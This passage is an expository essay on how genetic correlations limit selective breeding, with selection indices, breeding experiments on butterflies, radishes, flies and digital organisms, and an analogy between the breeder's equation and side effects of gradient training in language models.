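where βᵀ is β written as a row. When several traits are involved, they have to be on comparable scales first, for instance as percentages of their means. Otherwise a trait recorded in millimetres would seem to have a million times the variance of the same trait in metres.

Conditional evolvability also applies to wild populations. If natural selection keeps the side traits near an optimum, a target that starts to evolve will pull them away from it, and selection on them will push back until they stop moving. *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* therefore describes evolvability and conditional evolvability as the upper and lower limits of the response. In breeding, the response can fall below the lower limit, because a breeder may want the side trait to move against the correlation.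 If the breeder in the example keeps the gradient on the target at 0.5 but wants the side trait to fall by 1, the target rises by only 1.17.

### Lines of least resistance

In the two-trait example, about 80% of the total genetic variance lies along the axis where both traits rise together. Only the remaining 20% lies along the axis where the target rises and the side trait falls, which is roughly the direction this breeder cares about.

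Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, asked whether wild species tend to evolve along the longest axis of G. He measured five traits in threespine sticklebacks from a lake on Vancouver Island. The longest axis accounted for 71% of the genetic variance. It ran from slender fish with narrow mouths and many long gill rakers, which strain food from the water, to deep-bodied fish with wide mouths and few short rakers. Populations from other lakes and streams differed from each other in almost the same way. The main direction of difference among them was 18° from the longest axis, compared with the 68° expected by chance.

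When data on finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice were added, the average angle was about 35°. The bias seemed to last for at least four million years, and species that diverged at a large angle to the axis had not diverged far.

The shape of G may have held these animals to the easy direction, but Schluter could not rule out that natural selection shaped both G and the direction in which they evolved. Fish that eat plankton do well with one set of features and fish that feed on the lake bottom with another, so selection for both diets within a single lake could have built up variation along the line between them. Costa e Silva, Potts and Harrison (2020), in *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, found a similar alignment in four wood properties of the tree *Eucalyptus globulus* and discussed the same two explanations. If selection shaped both G and the direction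 of evolution in the fish, we can infer little from the alignment about where else they could have gone.

Even if the first is right, an unfavourable G usually slows evolution without making the optimum unreachable. A population with a single optimum and some variation in every direction first moves along the easy axis, then curves towards the optimum. A breeder with enough generations can reach a target the same way, provided G doesn't change too much in the meantime.

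### Directions with almost no variance

Blows and Hoffmann describe a conclusion drawn from decades of heritability and selection experiments, that almost any trait has some genetic variance. But a combination of traits can have none even when each trait in it varies, so breeders can't necessarily produce almost any animal.

Sztepanacz (2025), in *Introduction to Multivariate Quantitative Genetics*, gives an example with three traits, each with a genetic variance of 1. The genetic correlations are −0.625 between the first and second traits, 0.294 between the first and third, and 0.563 between the second and third. None of these looks alarming. Yet the combination

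0.556 × trait 1 + 0.643 × trait 2 − 0.525 × trait 3

has no genetic variance, so selection can't change it. If traits 1 and 2 each rise by one unit, trait 3 has to rise by about 2.3.

Suppose a breeder selects for trait 1. Holding only trait 2 constant would leave 61% of the response in trait 1, and holding only trait 3 constant would leave 91%, but holding both constant would leave none. The breeder could show in two careful experiments that trait 1 can be changed without changing trait 2, and without changing trait 3, and still be wrong to promise to change it while holding both constant.

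Geneticists can't easily tell whether real populations have such dead ends, because estimating covariances takes much more data than estimating variances, and sampling error makes G look more lopsided than it is. Sztepanacz explains that the standard methods overestimate the variance along the longest axes and underestimate it along the shortest ones. So some combinations that seem to have no variance may have a little. Hansen and Houle report that Mezey and Houle tested 20 independent dimensions of wing shape in the fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and found additive genetic variance in all of them.

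Some wing shapes are still harder to produce than others. Hansen and Houle used the same estimates to calculate how readily *D. melanogaster* could evolve the wing shape of each of seven other species without also changing in other directions. Autonomy, the share of the response that would remain under this restriction, ranged from 8% to 44%, so the restriction would remove between 56% and 92% of the response. The 8% was for the most similar species, and errors in measuring such a small difference may have lowered it. These directions were comparatively favorable, with more genetic variance than average.

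### What happens with many side traits

For a target with any number of side traits, the share of the response that survives when the breeder holds all of them is

1 − R²

where R² is the squared multiple correlation, the proportion of the target's additive genetic variance that the side traits jointly predict. With one side trait it is just r_A². With several that are uncorrelated with each other, it is the sum of their squared correlations with the target.

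Suppose eleven side traits are genetically uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the target, which most breeders would regard as fairly mild. R² is then 11 × 0.09 = 0.99, so holding all eleven constant leaves 1% of the response, and a gain of 2 units per generation becomes 0.02. A twelfth such trait could not exist, because the twelve together would account for 108% of the target's variance.

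Now take eleven side traits that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target and also with each other. The formula for k such traits is

R² = k × 0.5² / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.5)

For k = 11 this is 2.75/6, or about 0.46, which leaves 54% of the response.

| Side traits held | Response left: correlation 0.3 with target, none with each other | Response left: correlation 0.5 with target and with each other |
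|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 75% |
| 2 | 82% | 67% |
| 5 | 55% | 58% |
| 11 | 1% | 54% |

The traits in the right-hand column have stronger links to the target, but those links mostly overlap. The traits behave as if one common factor, such as overall body size, accounted for half of the genetic variance in every trait. Holding the first few side traits constant largely fixes that factor, so holding more of them constant removes little further variation in the target. The half of the target's variation unrelated to the factor stays available, so the loss can never exceed 50%, however many such traits are held constant. In the middle column, each side trait accounts for a separate 9% of the target's variation, so the losses add up.

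When a breeder wants to hold other traits constant, the number of independent links to the target trait matters more than the number of traits. Keeping 50 bones at their present length may require little more than keeping body size constant. Keeping a dozen unrelated aspects of health constant could be much harder, even if each is only weakly correlated with the target.

### Constraint in natural populations

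Strong selection ought to use up the genetic variation it acts on, yet nearly every trait in nature still has plenty. Walsh and Blows (2009), in *Abundant genetic variation + strong selection = multivariate genetic constraints*, argued that we should expect individual traits to keep their variation while the combinations that selection favours run short of it. A gene variant that improves two important traits will spread until every animal has it, and then it no longer adds to the variation. A variant that improves one trait at the expense of the other can persist for much longer. After enough selection, much of the remaining variation is in trade-offs between traits.

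*The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* reports ample genetic variance in the individual scent compounds on the bodies of male *Drosophila serrata* and *D. bunnanda* flies. Females prefer males with a particular blend of these compounds, but variation in that blend is scarce. Most of the genetic variation lay at about 75° to the direction females prefer in *D. serrata* and 88° in *D. bunnanda*. An angle of 90° would mean no overlap.

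The constraint is milder in birds. Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, estimated G for body mass and for wing, leg and bill length in ten populations of seven species. On average, genetic correlations reduced the predicted rate of adaptation by 28% compared with what it would have been if they were all zero. About 60% of the genetic variance was in overall size, while selection mostly favoured changes in other directions.

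Red deer on the Scottish island of Rum are a counterexample, because the genetic covariances between their traits helped the response to selection. In *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, Walling, Morrissey and colleagues (2014) studied survival to breeding age, age at first breeding, annual breeding success and adult lifespan in both sexes. They predicted that the response to selection would point about 35° away from the direction selection favoured. Most of this deviation came from some traits having more genetic variance than others, since setting all the covariances to zero reduced the angle only to 32°. The covariances roughly doubled the evolvability in the direction of selection (ratio 2.15, 95% interval 1.11 to 2.75). The estimates are imprecise, and earlier studies of the same herd found stronger constraint, apparently because they treated survival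 to breeding age differently.

Correlations between traits can help selection as well as hinder it. Natural selection favours deer that survive, breed early, breed often and live long, so a positive correlation between any two of these traits speeds up both. In the two-trait example, a gradient of 0.5 on both traits raises the target by 3.5, compared with 2 if the covariance were zero. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) make the general point in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that the effect depends on the geometry of selection and genetic variation together. The result for the deer is not evidence of steering ability, because someone who wanted longer-lived stags with no change in annual breeding success would be working against the same correlations that help natural selection.

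All of these figures are predictions from estimates of G, and selection experiments don't always confirm such predictions. *Experimental evolution of a pheromone signal* describes ten generations of selection on the share of acetates in the scent of the moth *Heliothis subflexa*. The acetates diverged from the control line by three-quarters of a standard deviation in each direction. The other components didn't change, although the researchers had expected them to. Selecting for correlated traits to change in opposite directions can also succeed for some traits and fail for others, as happened with the sizes and colours of butterfly eyespots.

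### Selection indices

Farm breeders have wanted several things at once for a long time. In 1943 the American geneticist L. N. Hazel published a method for combining them. The breeder first decides what one unit of genetic improvement in each trait is worth, say in money, and writes these values as a list a. The aim is to raise the total value of the animals' breeding values. The breeder can't see breeding values, only measurements, so Hazel's index gives each measurement a weight and adds them up. The weights that produce the largest expected gain in total value are

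b = P⁻¹Ga

where P is the matrix of phenotypic variances and covariances. Multiplying by G brings in the genetic links between traits, and multiplying by P⁻¹ allows for measurements that are noisy or that partly repeat each other. If the breeder somehow knew the breeding values exactly, P would equal G and the weights would simply be the values in a.

In that ideal case with the same two traits, a unit of the target is worth 1. The side trait is harmful, so a unit of it is worth zero or less. The chosen parents average one standard deviation above the mean on the index.

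| Value of one unit of the side trait | Change in target | Change in side trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 | +1.50 |
| −0.2 | +1.91 | +0.68 |
| −1/3 | +1.73 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +1.39 | −0.83 |

The first reductions in damage sacrifice little of the gain. Giving the side trait a modest negative value in the selection index, rather than leaving it out, removes more than half of the damage and reduces the gain by about 4%.

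In 1959 Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog published the restricted index, which maximizes the gain in total value while holding the expected change in chosen traits at zero. It gives the third row in this example. It suits a trait that is already where the breeder wants it, or one that is hard to value. If the side trait's true value were −0.2, the restricted index would give up slightly more of the target trait than avoiding the remaining harm was worth.

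Holding the side trait constant reduces the gain by 13% in the table, compared with 25% in the earlier calculation. The earlier calculation fixed the direct push on the target, while the table fixes the share of animals that the breeder keeps, which allows somewhat stronger gradients on both traits once the side trait is held. With that share fixed and exact breeding values, the fraction of the gain that remains is the square root of 1 − R². Eleven independent side traits with correlations of 0.3 would leave 10% of the gain instead of 1%, and the eleven overlapping ones would leave 74% instead of 54%. A 90% loss would still end most breeding programmes.

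The index also depends on a good estimate of G. Suppose the breeder believes the covariance is 3 when it is 4. They apply gradients of 0.5 and −1/6 and expect the side trait to stay the same, but it rises by 0.5 each generation. A breeder who keeps measuring the trait will notice this and can correct the weights.

### Fertility in dairy cattle

In the second half of the twentieth century, the average milk yield of an American dairy cow more than tripled through breeding and better feeding and management. Over the same decades, the fertility of Holsteins, the main breed, declined. Larger herds and changes in management probably contributed, but part of the decline was genetic. Estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility are usually unfavourable and moderate, often around −0.3. The national selection indices of the time gave fertility no weight.

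One reason for leaving it out was its low heritability. The usual American measure is daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period, and its heritability is only about 4%. For an animal's own record, the correlation between measurement and breeding value is the square root of the heritability, here 0.2. But a low heritability can mean that there is a great deal of environmental variation, not that there is little genetic variation. Averaging over many daughters removes most of the environmental noise. For n daughters by different mothers, the correlation between their average and the bull's breeding value is

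√[n(h²/4) / (1 + (n − 1)(h²/4))]

With a heritability of 0.04 and 100 daughters this is about 0.71, which is good enough to select on.

The US Department of Agriculture added daughter pregnancy rate to its main index, Net Merit, in 2003. The genetic decline in fertility levelled off and later reversed. García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the genetic trends for fertility, lifespan and udder health in American Holsteins had moved from near zero to clearly favourable, while yield kept improving. Norwegian Red breeders added fertility to their index in the early 1970s, and the breed largely avoided the decline.

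Neither case is a controlled experiment. Genomic selection, which predicts breeding values from DNA markers, arrived in the United States in 2009 and made selection on traits of low heritability much more effective, so the index doesn't account for all of the improvement. The Norwegian Red is a different breed with a different history. Still, American breeders improved yield and fertility at the same time, despite the genetic correlation between them. A genetic correlation of −0.3 leaves 91% of the genetic variation in fertility independent of yield, so this should have been possible all along. Decades of success in raising milk yield hadn't shown that it was possible, because nobody was selecting for both traits together.

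### Traits that nobody measures

Selecting on an index also changes traits that are not in it, each in proportion to its genetic covariance with the index. Leaving a trait out therefore means accepting whatever change the weights on the other traits produce. Fertility shifted in this way when the index contained only production.

Hazel's method can include traits that the breeder hasn't measured in the animals they are choosing between. For example, breeders can assess bulls for milk production by measuring their daughters' milk. A trait that is expensive to record can enter the goal if researchers have measured it in some related animals and estimated its covariances with traits that are cheaper to record. If nobody has measured the trait, there are no covariances to use, and giving it a high value in *a* has no effect.

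Protecting a measured trait can even harm an unmeasured one. Add a disease to the two-trait example, with a genetic variance of 1, no genetic correlation with the target and a correlation of −0.5 with the side trait. Its covariance with the side trait is then −1.5. Selection on the target alone leaves the disease unchanged. When the breeder adds the gradient of −1/6 to hold the side trait still, susceptibility to the disease changes by

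−1.5 × (−1/6) = +0.25

per generation. The records now look better than before, since the target is rising and the side trait is steady, while the animals are becoming more prone to a disease that nobody is tracking.

Broad measures offer some protection, as Muir's cage totals did against fatal pecking. Walling and colleagues could go further with the deer, because survival, age at first breeding, annual breeding success and lifespan together cover every way a trait can affect lifetime reproduction. Their list is complete because lifetime reproduction is the only criterion in natural selection, whereas a breeder who also cares whether the animal is in pain has no complete list of what to measure.

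## Why the same correlation can hide different machinery

The steering calculations rely on estimated genetic correlations, each of which condenses the effects of many genes into one number. A more direct way to learn whether two traits can come apart is to try to separate them. In antagonistic selection, the breeder pushes two correlated traits against their correlation, for instance by choosing animals in which one trait is large and the other small when the two usually go together. (Researchers can do something similar with a language model by training it for one behaviour and against another that tends to accompany it.)

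R = Gβ predicts how hard this should be. Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of V and a genetic correlation of r, and the breeder applies a selection gradient of size β to both. Each trait then changes by

V(1 + r)β if the breeder pushes both in the same direction

V(1 − r)β if the breeder pushes them in opposite directions

When the breeder selects both traits in the same direction, each responds by 1.58Vβ in the first population (r = 0.58) and by 2Vβ in the second (r = 1), which is only 27% more. When the breeder selects them in opposite directions, each responds by 0.42Vβ in the first population and by zero in the second, so selection can't separate the second population's traits.

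### Size and colour in butterfly eyespots

*Bicyclus anynana*, a small brown African butterfly, has a row of eyespots along the edges of its wings, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold outer ring. Selecting on the size of one eyespot changes the size of all of them. The same is true of colour, meaning how much of the eyespot is black rather than gold. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) asked whether selection could change two eyespots independently. They estimated the genetic correlation between the eyespots at 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour.

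The researchers studied size in the front and rear eyespots on the upper side of the forewing, and colour in two eyespots on the underside of the hindwing. They selected some lines to change both eyespots in the same direction and others to change them in opposite directions. Each treatment had two replicate lines, and unselected lines served as controls. In each generation, the researchers measured roughly 200 females per line, then bred the 35 to 40 most extreme with randomly chosen males.

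After ten generations of selecting both eyespots in the same direction, size had moved 4–6 standard deviations from the controls and colour 2–3, both well beyond the original range. Antagonistic selection on size also worked quickly, producing butterflies with one large and one small eyespot, combinations absent from the starting population. Antagonistic selection on colour produced no new combinations.

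The table shows the average response per unit of selection, which is the R/S of the breeder's equation added up over the experiment. Each figure is an average across both eyespots, both replicates and both versions of the treatment.

| Trait | Eyespots selected in the same direction | Eyespots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Colour responded more slowly than size even when both eyespots had to change together, which a lower heritability would explain. But if heritability were the only difference, the last figure would be about 0.13 rather than 0.02. Three of the eight measurements behind the 0.02 did not differ significantly from zero.

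Selection in the same direction had not revealed this. Both traits reached new extremes, and for both, the other eyespots changed along with the selected ones.

### A local signal and a shared threshold

Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how eyespots develop. While the butterfly is a pupa, cells at the centre of each future eyespot send out a chemical signal that weakens with distance. The surrounding tissue makes black pigment where the signal is strong and gold pigment where it is weaker. The strength of the signal determines the size of the eyespot, and the tissue's response thresholds determine how much of the eyespot is black.

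Suppose the signal has a strength of 16 at the centre of each of two eyespots and halves with every step outward. Tissue turns black where the signal is at least 4 and gold where it is between 2 and 4, so the black reaches two steps out and the gold three. A gene variant that doubles the signal in one eyespot extends its black to three steps and its gold to four, without affecting the other. But if the whole wing shares one threshold for black, a variant that raises it from 4 to 8 pulls the black inward by one step in both eyespots. Selection can find variants that make one eyespot larger than its neighbour, but not variants that make one golder than its neighbour. (The eyespot with the doubled signal also ends up slightly blacker, at three steps out of four instead of two out of three. The researchers allowed for this by scoring colour relative to what was typical for an eyespot of that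 diameter.)

The researchers tested the idea of a shared threshold by creating eyespots where butterflies don't normally have any. Piercing a pupa's wing at the right time makes the surrounding tissue react as if it had received the eyespot signal, and an extra eyespot forms around the wound. They pierced the forewings of butterflies from the colour lines, which they had bred for gold or black by selecting only on two hindwing eyespots. The extra eyespots were significantly golder in the gold lines than in the black lines, so selection on the hindwing had also changed how forewing tissue responded. Earlier experiments had found that extra eyespots were no larger in lines bred for large eyespots than in lines bred for small ones, as expected if selection on size changes the signal but not the tissue's response.

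This is good evidence that colour depends on the tissue's response and that the response can change across both wings at once. It doesn't rule out a threshold that varies from one part of a wing to another. The chemical model is also too simple. According to *Dynamic Physical Distortions of Butterfly Pupal Wings*, simple gradient models can't explain the variety of real eyespots or several experimental results, and physical distortion of the wing tissue may also carry the signal.

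Related species fit the explanation. In the genus *Bicyclus*, eyespots on the same wing often differ in size, while their colour tends to differ between species rather than within a wing. But natural selection could have produced the same pattern if predators or mates never favoured eyespots of mixed colours.

### Were the two correlations really alike?

The estimated genetic correlations are close, but their standard errors were 0.10 for size and 0.15 for colour, so the true values could be quite far apart.

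A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The figures in the table are responses divided by selection differentials, so the prediction has to include the phenotypic correlation, ρ, as well as the genetic one. If the two eyespots are equally variable and equally heritable, the rate of response to antagonistic selection, as a fraction of the rate in the same direction, should be

(1 − r)(1 + ρ) / [(1 + r)(1 − ρ)]

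With phenotypic correlations of 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour, the formula predicts 84% for size and 47% for colour. The observed figures were 96% for size, slightly better than predicted, and 17% for colour, much worse. But the formula would predict 17% for colour if the true genetic correlation were 0.87, which is only 1.3 standard errors above the estimate of 0.68.

So the butterflies' response may be consistent with R = Gβ. If a shared threshold causes nearly all the inherited variation in colour, the true genetic correlation should be close to 1, and accidents of development in each part of the wing would explain why the phenotypic correlation is so much lower. In that case G would reflect the machinery, but detecting this would take a much more precise estimate than Allen and colleagues could get from 174 families. It's also possible that the correlations really were similar and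 G didn't capture something about development. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, antagonistic selection revealed a difference that the estimated correlations had not.

The two experiments used different wing surfaces, but Allen and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the hindwing is simply harder to change one eyespot at a time. Antagonistic selection on the forewing eyespots had also separated the sizes of the two hindwing eyespots used in the colour experiment, by about two standard deviations, although nobody was selecting on them. Different founders are also an unlikely explanation for the different results, because the butterflies in both experiments came from the same large laboratory stock.

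A difference between the histories of eyespot size and eyespot colour is harder to rule out. Past natural selection may have favoured butterflies whose eyespots were all large or all small, creating linkage disequilibrium between genes for different eyespots. Antagonistic selection would quickly break up such a correlation. Alternatively, the stock may have happened to contain a few rare variants affecting the size of single eyespots and none affecting their colour.

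Ten generations is also a short time, and lines with about 40 mothers each produce few useful new mutations, so the experiment tested what selection could do with the variation already in the stock. In a fruit fly experiment recounted by Audet et al. (2024), Stewart and Rice selected for larger bodies in one sex and smaller bodies in the other for 250 generations, and a measurable response took more than 100. Someone who stopped after ten would have wrongly concluded that male and female size could not evolve separately.

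A high correlation between the sexes doesn't always cause such a delay. *Sexually antagonistic selection maintains genetic variance when sexual dimorphism evolves* reports a genetic correlation of 0.925 between male and female body size in seed beetles, yet ten generations of antagonistic selection increased the size difference between the sexes by 50%.

### Strong correlations that came apart

Wild radish flowers have a narrow tube formed by the petals, and the filaments that carry the pollen grow up through it. Plants with long tubes have long filaments. *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation* (Conner, Karoly and colleagues, 2011) reports a genetic correlation of 0.85 between the two lengths, with a standard error of 0.06. The correlation did not weaken during nine generations of random mating in large populations, so the cause is pleiotropy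 or extremely close linkage.

Conner and colleagues selected on the difference between filament length and tube length, so that the pollen would stick out of the flower in the "out" lines and sit inside it in the "in" lines. One pair of lines diverged by 3.4 standard deviations in eight generations and the other by 5.8 in nine. In the second pair, the "out" line ended up with filaments 1.12 mm longer and tubes 1.99 mm shorter than the "in" line. The researchers had never seen such extreme flowers among tens of thousands of plants from the same population.

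The correlation still slowed selection a great deal. In the original population, the additive genetic variance was 0.65 for filament length and 0.56 for tube length, and their covariance was 0.49. The variance of the difference between them is

0.65 + 0.56 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.23

The variance available to selection was 0.23. Without the covariance it would have been 1.21, about five times as much. Conner and colleagues likewise calculated that the two traits would have evolved five times faster with no covariance, and 11 times faster if selection had pushed both in the same direction. The lines still diverged quickly because selection was strong and 0.23 is a fairly large variance. They changed less than R = Gβ predicted, but the difference was within the prediction's margin of error.

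At the end of the experiment, filament and tube length were still highly correlated within every line, at 0.81 to 0.91. Selection had moved the average plant away from the old relationship between the traits without weakening their correlation among individual plants. This can easily happen when many genes each have a small effect. *The relationship between sexual dimorphism and intersex correlation* finds that for such traits, selecting males and females in opposite directions leaves the correlation between the sexes unchanged. A strong correlation after selecting to separate two traits therefore does not prove that the selection failed.

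Conner, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish, Raphanus raphanistrum*, suggest that small bees keep the two lengths correlated. These bees remove the most pollen when it sits near the opening of the tube, so plants with mismatched lengths leave fewer offspring. Other correlations have other causes. *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* compares the radish with fly bristles, where the cause seems to be linkage, and with flower size in male and female white campions, where one line lost almost all of its correlation after a few generations of selection. The paper finds no common pattern, though few studies have tried to tell the causes apart.

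Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014), in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, ran a similar test in mammals by breeding mice for longer shin bones at the same body weight. The genetic correlation between the two traits was between 0.40 and 0.48. After 14 generations, the selected mice had shin bones 9–13% longer than those of control mice, and their weight did not differ significantly. This is steering in the strict sense, and the situation that conditional evolvability describes. The gain was about a third smaller than R = Gβ predicted in one selected line and about a fifth smaller in the other.

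Eyespot colour looks like an exception. Conner and colleagues list ten earlier experiments that selected across a correlation between traits, and only two failed to separate the traits in the short term. But most of these experiments involved the sizes of body parts, which may be unusually easy to separate. Hardly any tested traits that compete for the same resources, the kind of link that breeders of dairy cows or broilers worry about most.

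### Fly wings that went back to normal

Antagonistic selection shows whether a breeder can reach a new combination of traits. Keeping that combination may be harder than reaching it, as an experiment on the proportions of fly wings showed.

In fruit flies, a vein called L2 is proportionally longer in large wings than in small ones. Among females in the starting population, a wing 10% larger had an L2 vein 10.9% longer. This relationship varies little across more than 100 related species that have been evolving separately for at least 50 million years, so biologists had reason to suspect that the way wings develop prevents it from changing.

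Geir Bolstad and colleagues tried to change the relationship between wing size and vein length in flies. A single fly has only one wing size and one vein length, so they had to select on the pattern across the population. To make the relationship steeper, they bred from large flies with long veins for their size and small flies with short ones. To make it shallower, they did the reverse. After 26 generations, females with 10% larger wings had veins that were 14.2% longer in the steep lines and 7.8% longer in the shallow lines. These values are at the outer edge of the range found among wild species.

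The researchers then stopped selecting. Norwegian SciTech News' *Searching for answers to a century old biological question* (2015) reports that the relationship returned to normal within 15 generations. Linkage disequilibrium probably explains little of this reversal. The best estimates of its share are no more than about 20%, with wide margins of error.

In other lines, the same team had selected on the vein's average length relative to the wing, lengthening it by about 8.5% or shortening it by 6.5% in seven generations. These lines kept nearly all of the change for 16 generations after selection stopped. If flies in the laboratory needed normal wings, these lines should have gone back too. Bolstad and colleagues therefore suspected that the genes behind the changed relationship also harmed some other, unmeasured trait, and that natural selection removed them for that reason.

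The change also depended on how well the flies were fed as larvae. When the researchers starved larvae from the selected lines late in development, the steep and shallow lines had almost the same relationship between vein and wing. A breeder who tested only well-fed flies would have thought the separation more secure than it was.

More recent work makes it more plausible that variants affecting fly wings also do hidden harm. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, measured the wings and reproductive success of about 1,800 flies. Flies with unusual wing shapes reproduced less, and the effect was mostly in males. Flies have little need to fly well in a small vial, and the 29 flies that lacked a vein crossing the wing did no worse than the rest. Brändén and De Lisle conclude that the variants behind unusual wings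 probably reduce reproduction through other traits. Their result is a little hard to reconcile with the lines that kept their changed vein length, unless natural selection on those lines was very weak.

The other trait might be as ordinary as wing size. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) found in simulations that strong selection on size alone slowed the divergence of wing shape about a hundredfold, because the same mutations affected both. Neither study tested the relationship that Bolstad and colleagues changed, so why it returned is still unknown.

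### Coupled functions in digital organisms

With evolving computer programs, researchers can run such experiments for thousands of generations and inspect every gene. In Avida, a research platform, small programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. Those that perform certain logical operations get more time and so leave more copies.

One set of experiments began with a program that could perform three operations, EQU, OR and AND. The researchers disabled its instructions one at a time to see which operations each supported. EQU needed all the instructions that OR needed, all those that AND needed, and some others. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, the programs evolved to perform OR and AND more often too. When they rewarded only OR or only AND, all 100 populations lost EQU. This asymmetry makes sense because a mutation can break EQU without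 affecting the simpler operation being rewarded.

Judged by these results, OR and AND had much the same relationship to EQU. The researchers then rewarded EQU while penalising one of the simpler operations. All 100 populations lost OR when it carried the penalty, but only 47 of 100 lost AND, even after an average of more than 2,800 generations. (The penalty for AND was lighter, two units for every three for OR, which may explain part of the difference.)

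AND was hard to lose without damaging something else. Of the 46 populations in which researchers could analyse the loss, 44 had changed one or both of two instructions from the same set of four. In 27 of the 46, two or more mutations had occurred in a single generation. This was about 12 times as often as chance would predict, which suggests that a single mutation often brought no benefit. Unlike the butterfly lines, these populations had plenty of time for new mutations, yet more than half still didn't separate the two operations.

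The penalty on AND also improved EQU, which a simple trade-off would not predict. Populations penalised for AND ended up performing EQU an average of 343 times per lifetime, compared with 261 for populations rewarded for EQU alone. They were also fitter when the researchers moved them into the environment without the penalty. Most of the mutations that removed AND would have been harmful in that environment when they first appeared, so populations that evolved there rarely got through this harmful stage to the better version of EQU.

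## How far gradient training follows the same equation

Avida's programs evolved by mutation and selection, so R = Gβ was a reasonable starting point for them. Fine-tuning a language model involves no population, but the side effects of one small training step follow an equation of the same form.

### Side effects of one training step

Suppose a developer can score two behaviours of a model, A and B, and each score changes smoothly with the parameters. The score for A might be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a set of correct answers. The gradient of A, written ∇A, lists how steeply A rises with each parameter. To raise A, the training program changes the list of parameters, θ, by

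Δθ = η∇A

where η is the learning rate, another name for the step size. (The sign is positive because the aim is to raise a score, not to lower a loss.) To find the effect on B, multiply the distance each parameter moves by B's slope for that parameter, then add up the results. Mathematicians call this kind of sum a dot product. If the step is small,

change in A ≈ η ∇A · ∇A

change in B ≈ η ∇A · ∇B

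Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇A is (3, 0), ∇B is (2, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of training on A raises the first parameter by 0.3 and doesn't change the second. A rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. B also rises, by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, even though the model wasn't trained on B, because B also depends on the first parameter.

The dot products fit in a table, K:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
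| B | 6 | 8 |

If the developer trains on both behaviours at once, with a list of weights w, the changes are ηKw. Compared with R = Gβ, K replaces G and w replaces β. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. They usually define it for a model's outputs on particular inputs, but it can be defined the same way for any smooth score calculated from those outputs.

To hold B still, the developer removes the part of A's gradient that lies along B's, which is the same as giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −0.75. The step becomes 0.1 × (1.5, −1.5), which leaves B unchanged and raises A by 0.45, half as much as before. The counterpart of the genetic correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, here 6/√(9 × 8), or about 0.71. Its square, 0.5, is the fraction of A's gain that is lost, the same rule as in breeding.

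As in breeding, the target's own response does not indicate this tradeoff. A would still have risen by 0.9 if B's gradient had been (0, 2), in which case B would have been unaffected, or (3, 0), in which case no small step could have changed one without the other.

K resembles G because both are sums, K over parameters and G over genes. A gene contributes 2p(1 − p)a_x a_y to the genetic covariance of two traits, where a_x and a_y are its effects on them. A parameter contributes the product of its slopes for A and B. Slopes therefore correspond to gene effects, but K has no counterpart to 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as one variant replaces the other.

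If two genes have effects on traits A and B that match the slopes in the example, and all variants have a frequency of one half, the genetic correlation is 0.71, the same as the cosine. When selection on A then raises the frequency of the first gene's favoured variant to 95%, it uses up most of the variation in A. The variance of A falls from 4.5 to about 0.86, and its correlation with B falls to 0.40. By contrast, the model's first parameter can keep moving as easily as before, provided the slopes stay the same.

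### Formal links between selection and learning

Several researchers have connected the two equations more generally. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that biologists use to split any change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from some individuals leaving more descendants than others, and the other from differences between parents and offspring. Frank rearranges this into

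Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the force, usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter or trait. The matrix M rescales the force and may mix its directions. The term b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

Lande's equation is the case in which M is a covariance matrix and f is the selection gradient. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate times the identity matrix, so each parameter's update depends only on its own slope. Correlated responses in a model therefore arise because several behaviours depend on the same parameters.

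Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. No experiment could contradict it, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuned models behave like bred animals. It is more useful for finding where the two differ. In natural populations, M is the covariance matrix that resulted from their history, while the designer of a learning algorithm chooses M.

The choice of training algorithm can even reverse a side effect when the model and training data stay the same. Adam, a widely used algorithm, scales the step for each parameter separately. Its first step moves every parameter by the same distance, up or down according to the sign of the slope. If ∇A is (3, 1), ∇B is (−1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1, a plain gradient step raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.1. Adam's first step moves both parameters up by 0.1, which raises A by 0.4 and B by 0.1. A forecast of side effects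 therefore has to account for the training algorithm as well as the gradients.

Some algorithms are closer to breeding. CMA-ES, which Frank discusses, tests a population of parameter settings and moves the average towards the best performers. Unlike strong natural selection, it is designed to maintain enough variation for the search to continue.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) makes the comparison in the other direction, treating evolution as a kind of learning. In this account, Lande's equation describes a population climbing a fitness slope, and the covariance matrix determines how far it moves in each direction. The genotype corresponds to the model's trainable parameters, and the organism's traits correspond to the activity of its artificial neurons. Vanchurin obtains the trait covariance by multiplying the genotype covariance on both sides by the slopes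 of the traits with respect to the genotype. With the identity matrix in place of the genotype covariance, the formula gives K.

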